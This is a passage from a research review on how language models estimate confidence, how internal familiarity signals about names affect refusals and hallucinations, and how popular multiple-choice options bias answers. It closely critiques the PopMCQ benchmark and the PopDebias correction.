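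Whether an AUC of 81.9 is good depends on GPT-4o's accuracy, which is the AUC that uninformative confidence would get. We can roughly estimate that accuracy because direct prompting and comparisons rank the same answers. Between the two methods, AUROC rises by 0.064 and AUC by 3.2 points. Extrapolating linearly to an AUROC of 0.5, where confidence is uninformative, gives an accuracy of about 74%. If this estimate is roughly right, the difficulty judgments contain a good deal of information about which answers are wrong.

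The information in GPT-4o's confidence judgments may not be about GPT-4o in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions before they tried. On general-knowledge questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The average judgment of all the models predicted GPT-4o's correct answers slightly better than GPT-4o's own repeated judgments did (AUROC 0.751 versus 0.731). The gap was much wider for Claude 3 Haiku (0.750 versus 0.622). When two models disagreed about whether they could answer a question, the disagreement barely predicted which of them would do better, and it predicted nothing among models of similar overall accuracy.

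The 2023 paper by Shrivastava and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ranked GPT-4's answers by the probabilities that Llama 2, a much weaker model, gave to its own answers. This ranking had an AUC of 82.1, compared with 80.5 for GPT-4's own stated confidence. Their explanation was that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

Judging a question's difficulty can thus help find errors even if the model can't access its own knowledge. Moran and Whiting used only yes-or-no judgments, which may have hidden finer self-knowledge, and their models made these judgments before answering. The extra 5.3 points that GPT-4o gained when it saw its answers might reflect knowledge specific to that model, but they might also come from checking whether an answer looks plausible, or from the different prompt.

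Comparing questions seems to help models judge how difficult they are. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes a 2024 study by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. Its judgments had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.404 when it compared questions and 0.183 when it rated them one at a time. Better judgments of difficulty could explain some of the gain in confidence estimation.

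### Newer models

All five models are old, and no published study appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reuses the comparisons for programming questions but doesn't measure how well the comparisons identify errors.

Newer work suggests that the direct baseline has become harder to beat, at least for factual questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of at least 0.74 in Dai and Wang's tests, whereas none of the five models here reached 0.70 with direct prompting. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 trivia questions. Agreement with three further samples did much worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, which reverses the order of the two baselines in the 2025 paper. These figures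 are uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors, and three samples are far fewer than 15. But if stated confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones this well, comparisons can improve on it only slightly.

On other tasks, stated confidence leaves more room for improvement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. Comparisons might not help, because a model that consistently mistakes a misleading cue for a good one could make the same mistake when it compares two questions.

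### From correct answers to prior knowledge

In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, models choosing which of two questions they were more confident about tended to choose the one they had answered correctly. They did so often enough that their choices produced a better ranking than a single stated confidence score.

The evidence doesn't show that what a model learned in training causes its preference. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't change what any model knew or measure how familiar it was with the names or topics in the questions. Their only stand-in for knowledge was correctness, which isn't a very good one because a model can guess the right option, and in abstract algebra it may work out an answer it never learned.

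The results also don't rule out familiarity as the cause. If models know more about familiar topics, a model that always preferred the more familiar question would tend to prefer the one it had answered correctly. In the earlier example of famous and obscure people, confidence that depended only on fame raised the AUC by 14 points, which is more than the average gain from comparisons over direct prompting for any model here.

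TruthfulQA comes closest to separating the two, because its questions have wrong answers that are widely repeated. Comparisons did worse there than self-consistency for four of the five models, and worse than direct prompting as well for GPT-4 and Gemini. We would expect this if the models tended to prefer familiar falsehoods. The evidence is weak, though, because comparisons also did badly on CommonsenseQA, which isn't designed around such falsehoods.

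## How models represent that a name is familiar

Researchers can look for familiarity inside a model before it generates an answer. As the model processes a question, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each list contains 2,304 numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point h in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

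A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for familiarity, researchers record h for questions about real and invented names, and fit weights w and b so that

P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the real names and low for the invented ones. They then test it on other names. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use that information for anything.

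A feature is a direction in the same space that corresponds to something recognisable, such as basketball. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It approximates each h as a constant plus a sum of directions d₁, d₂, ... with strengths a₁, a₂, ..., and its training minimises

(error of the approximation)² + λ × (number of strengths that aren't zero).

The second term means that only a few features are active at a time, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to.

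Steering changes a model's activations while it runs by replacing an activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the size of the change. If this changes what the model writes, then d can affect the model's behaviour. But a large α may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse.

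Some features scored well on all four kinds of name. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. The best features were in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones. The researchers sorted names by what the model could recall, but most names that a model knows nothing about are also unfamiliar to it, so these features could track either knowledge or familiarity.

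Steering these features can change how often a model refuses to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. The researchers had found both features in the base model, which had no chat training, so chat training seems to have used an existing recognition signal. The steering was very strong, at about twice the usual size of the activations in those layers.

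The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about it. Familiarity may therefore affect how well the model recalls a fact, as well as whether it answers.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated much of the model with 30 million features, traced which features activated or suppressed others on a given question, and tested the results by changing those features in the original model.

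One question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and another asked the same about Michael Jordan. The model apologised that it had no record of Batkin, and answered "Basketball" for Jordan. The proposed circuit works as follows:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
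3. If the model recognises the name, as with Jordan, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
4. Other features, activated by the word "sport", push the model to name a sport. They determine the reply only if the "can't answer" features are weak enough.

The model thus refuses by default, and recognising a name turns this refusal off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

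The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to turn off the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The model could answer a question about Darwin's grandmother wrongly for the same reason.

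This is a partial account of a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change features by large amounts compared with normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although the circuit implies that it would.

### Degrees of familiarity

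Telling real names from invented ones is a crude test of familiarity, because real names include obscure ones like Aspdin as well as famous ones like Darwin. In the study of 1,440 Polish names, Brzezinka trained probes to separate the most-viewed 30% of real names from invented ones. On names left out of training, the probes for the largest model in each of four families reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, so the models' activations added information, but much of the task could be done from how natural a name looked.

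Familiarity correlates more strongly with page views in the two Polish-adapted families, Bielik and PLLuM, and this seems to come from exposure to Polish text. PLLuM's developers trained existing models further on Polish, and the rank correlation rose from 0.10 in the original Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.36.

Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may still have a graded familiarity signal despite the weak correlations, because a probe that has learned to separate famous names from invented ones may give almost every real name a similar score. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that the output of a single attention head in the older Gemma 2 2B separated common from obscure real entities almost perfectly on English questions (AUROC 0.993).

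### Steering refusals

Gemma-4-12B was the only model in Brzezinka's study that refused to answer questions about unfamiliar people. That made it possible to test whether familiarity affects refusals. The experiment used 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The familiarity direction was the average of the activations for the well-known names minus the average for all the others, taken at one middle layer. Adding or subtracting it changed the share of questions that the model refused:

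| Athletes | No steering | Pushed towards "familiar" | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | – |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | – |

With steering, the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 0.73 to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Without steering, the few well-known athletes it refused to describe tended to have lower familiarity scores.

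Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal, but they mostly turned the output into nonsense, so this comparison doesn't show that familiarity in particular caused the refusals. The direction might also reflect other differences between the groups, such as how ordinary the names look. And because Brzezinka applied the push throughout the answer, the result doesn't establish that the model's own recognition of a name normally determines whether it refuses.

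Other directions that detect familiarity don't control refusals in the same way. Galeone and colleagues could separate real from invented names perfectly from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards. But shifting activations along the difference between the two groups' averages made the model invent more answers, though they had hoped for more refusals. They also found a feature that was active for 88% of invented names and no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

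This seems to conflict with the near-total refusals that Ferrando and colleagues produced in the same model, but the two groups steered with different features. Many directions can separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but only some of them influence what the model does next, and their angle to a refusal direction doesn't show which ones. Galeone and colleagues measured the cosine between their detection and refusal directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was only 0.12, but they found equally low values for some behaviours that were easy to steer. In Gemma-4-12B, the familiarity direction controlled refusals completely, even though its cosine with a separate refusal direction was −0.14.

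### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity and factual recall in four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model answered "Who is ...?" five times for each of 42 well-known athletes. Another language model graded the answers twice, once with a strict instruction and once with a lenient one that allowed omissions but not invented achievements.

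| Model | Probe AUROC, well-known vs invented | All five answers right (strict) | All five right (lenient) | At least three right (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model couldn't reliably describe any of the famous athletes without a mistake. The separation was just as clear between famous athletes and obscure real ones, so it doesn't depend on the invented names being odd. A model can therefore represent a name as familiar without being able to answer correctly about the person.

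The zero in the table exaggerates the gap, though. The strict grader failed answers that were cut off by the length limit, and it failed an athlete for one invented title among five otherwise correct answers. By the most lenient count, the smallest model usually described 19 of the 42 athletes correctly, so it had some knowledge of these people as well as familiarity with their names. The probe scores were also near their maximum in the smallest model, so they can't show whether familiarity grows with model size too.

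Separating right from wrong answers is harder when the people are all famous, and Brzezinka found no consistent evidence that the signal can do it. A probe reached 0.93 for the 11B model, but one for the 1.5B model scored 0.58, lower than a probe trained on shuffled labels. With only 42 names and many layers to choose from, some high scores will occur by chance.

When names vary widely in fame, familiarity helps predict mistakes. In the larger set of Polish names, Brzezinka found that Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% for the tenth of names with the fewest page views to 68% for the tenth with the most. The familiarity probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which names the model would mostly get wrong, and it added information beyond page views and the type of name. Confidence based on this signal would usefully be lower for an obscure athlete than for a famous one, but it would help little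 in deciding which claims about the famous athlete to trust.

Models may also have signals that more closely track whether they know the answer to a particular question. Ferrando and colleagues looked at activations after the model had read the whole question, just before it answered. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Gemma model, they found a feature that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements that something was unknown or undisclosed.

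A model can have a familiarity signal and still not admit ignorance. Two thirds of the athletes in the Bielik study were obscure or invented, but the four models refused only twice in 2,520 answers. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But with the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes. In the larger set, it refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of the time for cities. Refusals therefore reflect how developers trained a model to behave, as well as what it recognises.

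### Familiarity and stable beliefs

Familiarity may also affect whether a model sticks to a judgment. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each model judged whether a statement was true, false or neither, then judged it again after a list of 100 statements about things that don't exist. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

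The researchers measured the share of true statements that a model accepted at first but no longer called true after reading the list. For cities, the median across models was 27% after familiar fiction and 51% or 53% after unfamiliar inventions, depending on which real or fictional words the invented ones resembled. For word meanings, it was 34% after familiar fiction and 49% or 67% after unfamiliar inventions.

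The true statements were the same each time, so this result concerns the familiarity of the surrounding text. It doesn't show that models hold more firmly to facts about familiar things. A list of 100 statements about nonexistent places might simply make "neither true nor false" seem a more suitable answer. Some weaker evidence concerns the familiarity of the facts themselves. In 15 of the 21 models, the abandoned statements included a group about rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine. Dies and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and they used another language model to propose the themes.

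The researchers also trained probes to recognise true statements, then retrained them with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Retraining changed the classification of fewer than 8% of the true statements that the probes had previously classified as true. The distinction between true and untrue statements in the models' activations was therefore far more stable than the models' answers.

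### From refusals to stated confidence

Apart from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. The steering results come from one model, Gemma-4-12B, and 126 names, and the same person wrote both studies of Polish names. Those studies also used only one general question about each name, so they can't show whether the signal would differ between a question about Darwin's best-known book and one about his grandmother. That difference matters for separating familiarity with a name from knowledge of the specific fact being asked about.

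Most of the steering experiments measured refusals, but a model that answers may still state low confidence. Ferrando and colleagues came closest to testing stated confidence when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song. Without steering, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature made it lean slightly further towards "yes" for unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made it lean less towards "yes" for known ones.

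Familiarity bias concerns a model's confidence in a particular answer, not whether it knows a name. To test for the bias by steering, researchers would have to let the model answer normally, keep that answer fixed, and change the familiarity signal only while the model rates its confidence. Otherwise the steering could also change how well the model recalls the fact, so a drop in confidence might be justified.

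## Why models choose well-known answer options, and how sure they are of them

Familiarity can affect a model's confidence by changing which answer the model gives, before it rates that answer. When confidence is the probability of the chosen option, anything that makes a well-known option more probable can change both the choice and the confidence.

### How common an answer is, and how well it fits

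The probability that a model gives an answer depends partly on how well the answer fits the question and partly on how common the answer is in general. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) = P(answer) × P(question | answer) / P(question).

P(answer) is the prior, the probability of the answer before the model has seen the question. P(question) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

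*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that models such as GPT-3 preferred answers that are frequent in training text, for example "United States" over "Saint Lucia". Its correction, contextual calibration, puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the question to estimate the prior, then divides each answer's probability by that estimate. Suppose a model must choose the country where the economist Arthur Lewis was born, which is Saint Lucia. With made-up probabilities, the correction works like this:

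| | United States | Saint Lucia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the question | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability given "N/A" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| Ratio rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The question made Saint Lucia four times as probable as it was without the question, but that wasn't enough to overcome the prior.

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) recommends a similar division because a good answer whose probability is split between several wordings can score lower than a worse one with a single common wording. The divisor is the answer's probability after a short neutral phrase, usually the end of the question.

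Later work estimated the prior in other ways. *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023) used an empty string and a mask marker as well as "N/A". *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a method that uses random words from the task's own texts. The survey also cites evidence that models favour certain option letters. When a model answers "B" instead of "United States", the frequency of the words "United States" no longer directly affects its output, so a preference for famous options must come from how the model evaluates the options in the prompt.

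Dividing out the prior makes sense when every option is equally likely to be right before anyone reads the question. But if the United States is the right answer to most questions of this kind, a model that favours it will be right more often, and dividing out the prior can make its answers worse.

### Six versions of the same question

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how the popularity of wrong options affects a model's choice in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, contains 12,210 questions from four datasets: EntityQuestions (more than three quarters of the questions), Natural Questions, MuSiQue and WebQuestions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and a program then used Wikipedia page views to choose three of them in six different ways. Popularity scores run from 0 to 1, and the most popular option in each question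 scores 1.

The researchers tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and took the letter with the highest probability as each model's choice. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and datasets. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Wrong options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
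| Gradient | Three at different levels, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
| None of the above | The most popular one and two of the least popular; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% |

On average, models were slightly more accurate in the popular trap than in the reverse control. If famous wrong options drew models away from the right answer, we would expect accuracy to be clearly lower in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that famous options can be easier to rule out when they have little to do with the question. They argue that the bias affects the kind of mistakes models make, but not necessarily the number.

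### Results that follow from the design

Their main evidence is a strong negative correlation between the popularity of the option a model chose in the popular trap and whether it was right (−0.86 on average on MuSiQue). But every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the right one, so this correlation would be strongly negative even if the model ignored popularity.

We can estimate how negative. Let a be the model's accuracy, and suppose that every right choice has a lower popularity score than every wrong choice, with no ties. The rank correlation is then

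ρ = −√(3a(1 − a)).

This gives −0.75 for random guessing (a = 0.25) and −0.84 for the models' average accuracy on MuSiQue (37%). Ties among the famous wrong options can make the value even more negative. Gemma-3-1B had a correlation of −0.85, although its accuracy was 26%, barely better than guessing.

The same problem affects the paper's test on MuSiQue questions that five models had first answered correctly without seeing any options. When the models then got these questions wrong in the popular trap, they chose an option more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time. Even a random wrong choice in the trap should be more popular than the right answer.

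The paper's abstract also reports that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time. This figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue. Since all three wrong options in the trap are more popular than the right one, a model guessing at random would choose one of them 75% of the time.

The 66% "high-popularity selection rate" adds little evidence that models prefer well-known options, because it is close to the share of wrong answers in the trap condition. The rate is supposed to count only choices of the two most popular options, so random guessing would score 50% and 66% would suggest a real preference. However, the reported numbers don't seem to fit this definition. Falcon-7B got 26% of the MuSiQue questions right in the trap condition, about what guessing would give, yet its rate was 71%. Across all the open models, accuracy and this rate add up to about 97%, which leaves almost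 no choices for the third most popular option. This may be because several options tied for the highest score and all counted as popular.

### Whether famous options cause more mistakes

Accuracy is a better test because the design doesn't fix it in advance. The averages below are calculated from the results for individual models, except for the last WebQuestions figure, which is inferred from the overall average.

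| Dataset | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 44.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| MuSiQue | 35.3% | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Natural Questions | 43.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| WebQuestions | 46.3% | 42.6% | 47.4% |

The expected drop appeared only on WebQuestions, where 19 of the 22 models did worse in the trap than at baseline. On EntityQuestions, famous wrong options made the questions easier, most of all for Phi-2, which rose from 45.5% to 67.9%. Llama-3-8B barely changed on MuSiQue, from 44.9% to 45.5%. The effect of famous options therefore seems to depend on how well they fit the question.

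Abdallah and colleagues point out that 29% of the mistakes in the trap (14.8% of all questions) were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse control. But models also got about 20% of the questions right in the trap and wrong in the reverse control, as calculated from the accuracy figures. Some choices probably change whenever the wrong options or their positions change, so the 29% can't all be due to fame.

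The reverse control includes some baseline questions, because the researchers used the baseline version when there weren't enough obscure wrong options. This shows in the MuSiQue results, where the models' choices were on average 0.026 more popular than the right answer. That couldn't happen if the right answer were always the most popular option. A control without these questions might show a larger loss from famous options, but it wouldn't explain why the trap was easier than the baseline on three datasets.

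Recalling the answer beforehand helped some models but not others. Llama-3-8B chose correctly in the trap on 61% of the questions it had answered without options, compared with 45.5% of all questions. Gemma-2-9B had recalled the answers to 229 questions but chose correctly on only 33.5% of those, almost exactly its rate for all questions, so its mistakes weren't simply due to a lack of knowledge. But it also scored only 29.3% at baseline, so it may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. The researchers could attribute its mistakes to the famous options only if it did better on the same known questions with obscure options, and they don't report that comparison.

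### Commercial models

Commercial models, which the researchers tested on the 874 MuSiQue questions, showed the clearest losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% at baseline to 58.7% in the popular trap, and scored 67.3% in the reverse control. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%, and scored 64.6% in the reverse control. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, lost the least, falling from 70.1% to 64.5%.

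These losses are probably too large to be due to chance. Claude's loss of 6.4 points is about 2.8 standard errors, even if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. The losses are the paper's best evidence that famous wrong options can mislead a model.

However, the figures contradict each other. Claude reportedly chose the right answer 58.7% of the time and one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time. The right answer is the least popular option in the trap, so these shares shouldn't total more than 100%, but they add up to 109.2%. Gemini's figures have the same problem. At least one of the measures must be wrong or follow a different definition from the one given, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

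The famous options may also have been more plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o's plausibility ratings had rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.23 with popularity. The paper concludes that plausibility can't explain the results, but even a weak correlation could make the selected options more plausible when a program picks the three most popular of 20 candidates. Matching famous and obscure options for plausibility would separate the effects of popularity and plausibility. It might also explain why commercial models lost accuracy on the same dataset where open models gained a little.

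### When every named option is wrong

The "none of the above" version shows the effect of fame more clearly, because all three named options are wrong. The models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that models tend to choose popular names rather than express uncertainty.

Much of the difference could come from a reluctance to choose "None of the above", regardless of which names are offered. If the models had divided the remaining 89% of their choices evenly among the three names, each would have received about 30%. The most popular one received 34%, so the apparent preference for fame is only about 4 percentage points, and plausibility could explain part of that.

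Models also varied widely in how often they chose "None of the above." On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.2% of the time. Choosing it means rejecting all three names, which may take more knowledge than picking a likely one, so it isn't quite the same as expressing uncertainty.

### Confidence in a famous choice

Abdallah and colleagues also compared the models' confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen letter, with the popularity of the chosen option. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether that option was obscure, moderately popular or famous. But accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure choices (popularity scores up to 0.3) to 0.03 for famous ones (scores above 0.7).

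A user who relied on these probabilities would be badly misled about the famous choices. But the result shows only that confidence didn't fall for these choices, which doesn't mean that fame raised it. The low accuracy comes mainly from the design. Only 4% of the right answers in MuSiQue have popularity scores above 0.7, whereas every question in the trap has at least one famous wrong option, so even a random guesser who picked a famous option would almost always be wrong. Fame isn't such a strong sign of error in ordinary questions, so there was no reason to expect the models to treat it as one.

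In the popular trap, 20 of the 22 models were less confident in their more popular choices on MuSiQue, although the correlations were weak, between −0.27 and 0.02. In the reverse control, all 22 correlations were positive, reaching 0.30. If fame strongly raised confidence, we might expect positive correlations in both versions. The simplest explanation for the change of sign is that the models were somewhat more confident when they were right, since right answers are always the least popular in the trap and often the most popular in the reverse control.

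Fame could still have a smaller effect on confidence, masked by the effect of being right. Llama-3-8B's average confidence on MuSiQue rose from 0.758 at baseline to 0.775 in the trap, a larger rise than the 0.6-point gain in its accuracy. But the famous options might have been easier to rule out on some questions and more tempting on others, and the average doesn't separate the two. A direct test would compare confidence in famous and obscure choices that are equally likely to be right. These results also concern only the probability of a letter, and stated confidence could behave differently.

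### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues also developed a correction, PopDebias, which follows the older idea of dividing out a prior. It bases the prior on popularity on Wikipedia, whereas contextual calibration uses the model's response to an empty input. Popularity is a reasonable stand-in for how readily a model produces a name, since page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probabilities that the 22 models gave to the tokens in each name. This relationship was much stronger than the one in Brzezinka's probes of Polish names.

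PopDebias first estimates b, the strength of the popularity prior on a particular question. A small regression model predicts b from the model's highest probability, the popularity of its choice and the spread of popularity among the options. The researchers fit it on about 10% of the questions, using their correct answers. The method then gives each option a weight,

w = 1 − b × (option's popularity / highest popularity in the question),

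multiplies the option's original probability by w, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This step approximates dividing by the prior, but avoids dividing by very small numbers.

The last step, tempering, lowers confidence by moving the probabilities towards an even split. With q as the reweighted probability, the final probability for a question with four options is

γq + (1 − γ)/4, where γ = 1 − b × c × ψ.

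Here c is the model's highest original probability, and ψ measures how unevenly popularity is spread, from 0 when all options are equally popular to 1 when one option has all the popularity. Tempering doesn't change which option comes first. The paper gives this example, in which b is 0.73 and C is the right answer:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
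| Original probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Reweighted probability | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| After tempering | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The correction changes the choice from A to C. The example sets ψ to 1, but the paper's formula gives about 0.05 for these popularity scores, so tempering would barely change the probabilities.

In the popular trap, PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. It also improved calibration, reducing Llama-3-8B's expected calibration error on EntityQuestions from 0.194 to 0.064. Telling the models that popular options might be wrong had little effect by comparison. On MuSiQue, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

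These gains don't show that PopDebias recovers knowledge that popularity had hidden. In the trap, the least popular option is always right, so anyone with the page views could answer every question correctly without reading it. PopDebias uses the same clue. If a model gives all four options equal probability, any positive b makes PopDebias choose the least popular option.

Falcon-7B's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 26.1%, about the level of guessing, to 77.0%, while Llama-3-8B's rose only from 45.5% to 67.0%. Falcon's probabilities were closer to an even split, so the popularity weights could change its choices more easily. The improvement in calibration has the same weakness, because part of it comes from making more of the answers right.

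PopDebias helped less when popularity revealed less about the right answer, with an average gain of 7.2 points at baseline and 2.5 points in the reverse control. Abdallah and colleagues take the small gain in the reverse control as a sign that the method doesn't correct for popularity when popularity is helpful. But even there, PopDebias moved choices away from popular options, which should hurt when the right answer is the most popular. The baseline questions mixed into this condition may account for the gain. A fairer test would mix equal numbers of traps and true reversals without labeling them for the method, so that popularity alone couldn't identify the answer.

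The method applies only to multiple-choice questions. It needs the probability and a popularity score of every option, as well as some questions with known answers.

Still, removing the effect of popularity would be a mistake when fame is good evidence. If someone half remembers who wrote a famous play, the better-known of two playwrights may well be the better guess. We can learn little about such cases from PopMCQ, because it includes only questions with at least three wrong candidates that are more popular than the right answer.

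## Whether stated confidence follows fame or knowledge of the fact

The experiments with famous answer options measured the probability a model gave to an answer's letter. Stating confidence as a number is a separate step, which may depend more on how familiar the question looks. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared stated confidence with the fame of a question's subject and with whether the model knew the fact.

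The study used 200 questions from PopQA, the set that Mallen and colleagues built from Wikidata, half about the most-viewed subjects and half about the least-viewed. It tested eight models, counting Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice because each ran with and without extended reasoning. Every question came with a document that gave a wrong answer, such as "politician" as the occupation of the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki. In one condition, the document came after the model's own answer from an earlier test, which was included in the conversation. In the other two, the model had instructions either to use only the document or to rely on its own knowledge. The model reasoned, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave a final answer.

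Confidence had a rank correlation of 0.305 with page views across all the questions, but −0.005 among the obscure subjects alone. Models were still slightly more confident about obscure subjects when they had answered correctly before seeing any document (r = 0.134), though that difference accounts for only about 2% of the variation in their ratings.

### A step between two groups

The overall correlation comes from the difference between the two groups. Jeripity Venkata describes the typical ratings as 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, with no gradual rise within either group. If a model gave exactly those ratings, the rank correlation between fame and confidence would be 0.87, even though fame made no difference within a group. The actual correlation is lower because the groups' ratings overlap. The study left out subjects of intermediate fame, so it can't show whether confidence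 rises gradually with fame or jumps at some point.

A step of this kind isn't necessarily a bias, because the difference in confidence may match a difference in accuracy, which the study didn't check. Jeripity Venkata cites the correlation of −0.005 to advise readers not to trust a confident claim about Beethoven more than one about an obscure Irish poet just because Beethoven is famous. But that correlation shows only that confidence didn't rise with fame among obscure subjects, and it may be weak evidence even of that, because page views probably vary too little within that group to reveal a modest effect.

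### What the contradicting document changes

The ratings also measure something other than ordinary confidence in an answer. For the obscure subjects, models' ratings averaged 4.42 when they kept to the correct answer and 2.98 when they adopted the document's. A model that knew the fact but deferred to the document might reasonably give a low rating, which would weaken the link between confidence and knowledge.

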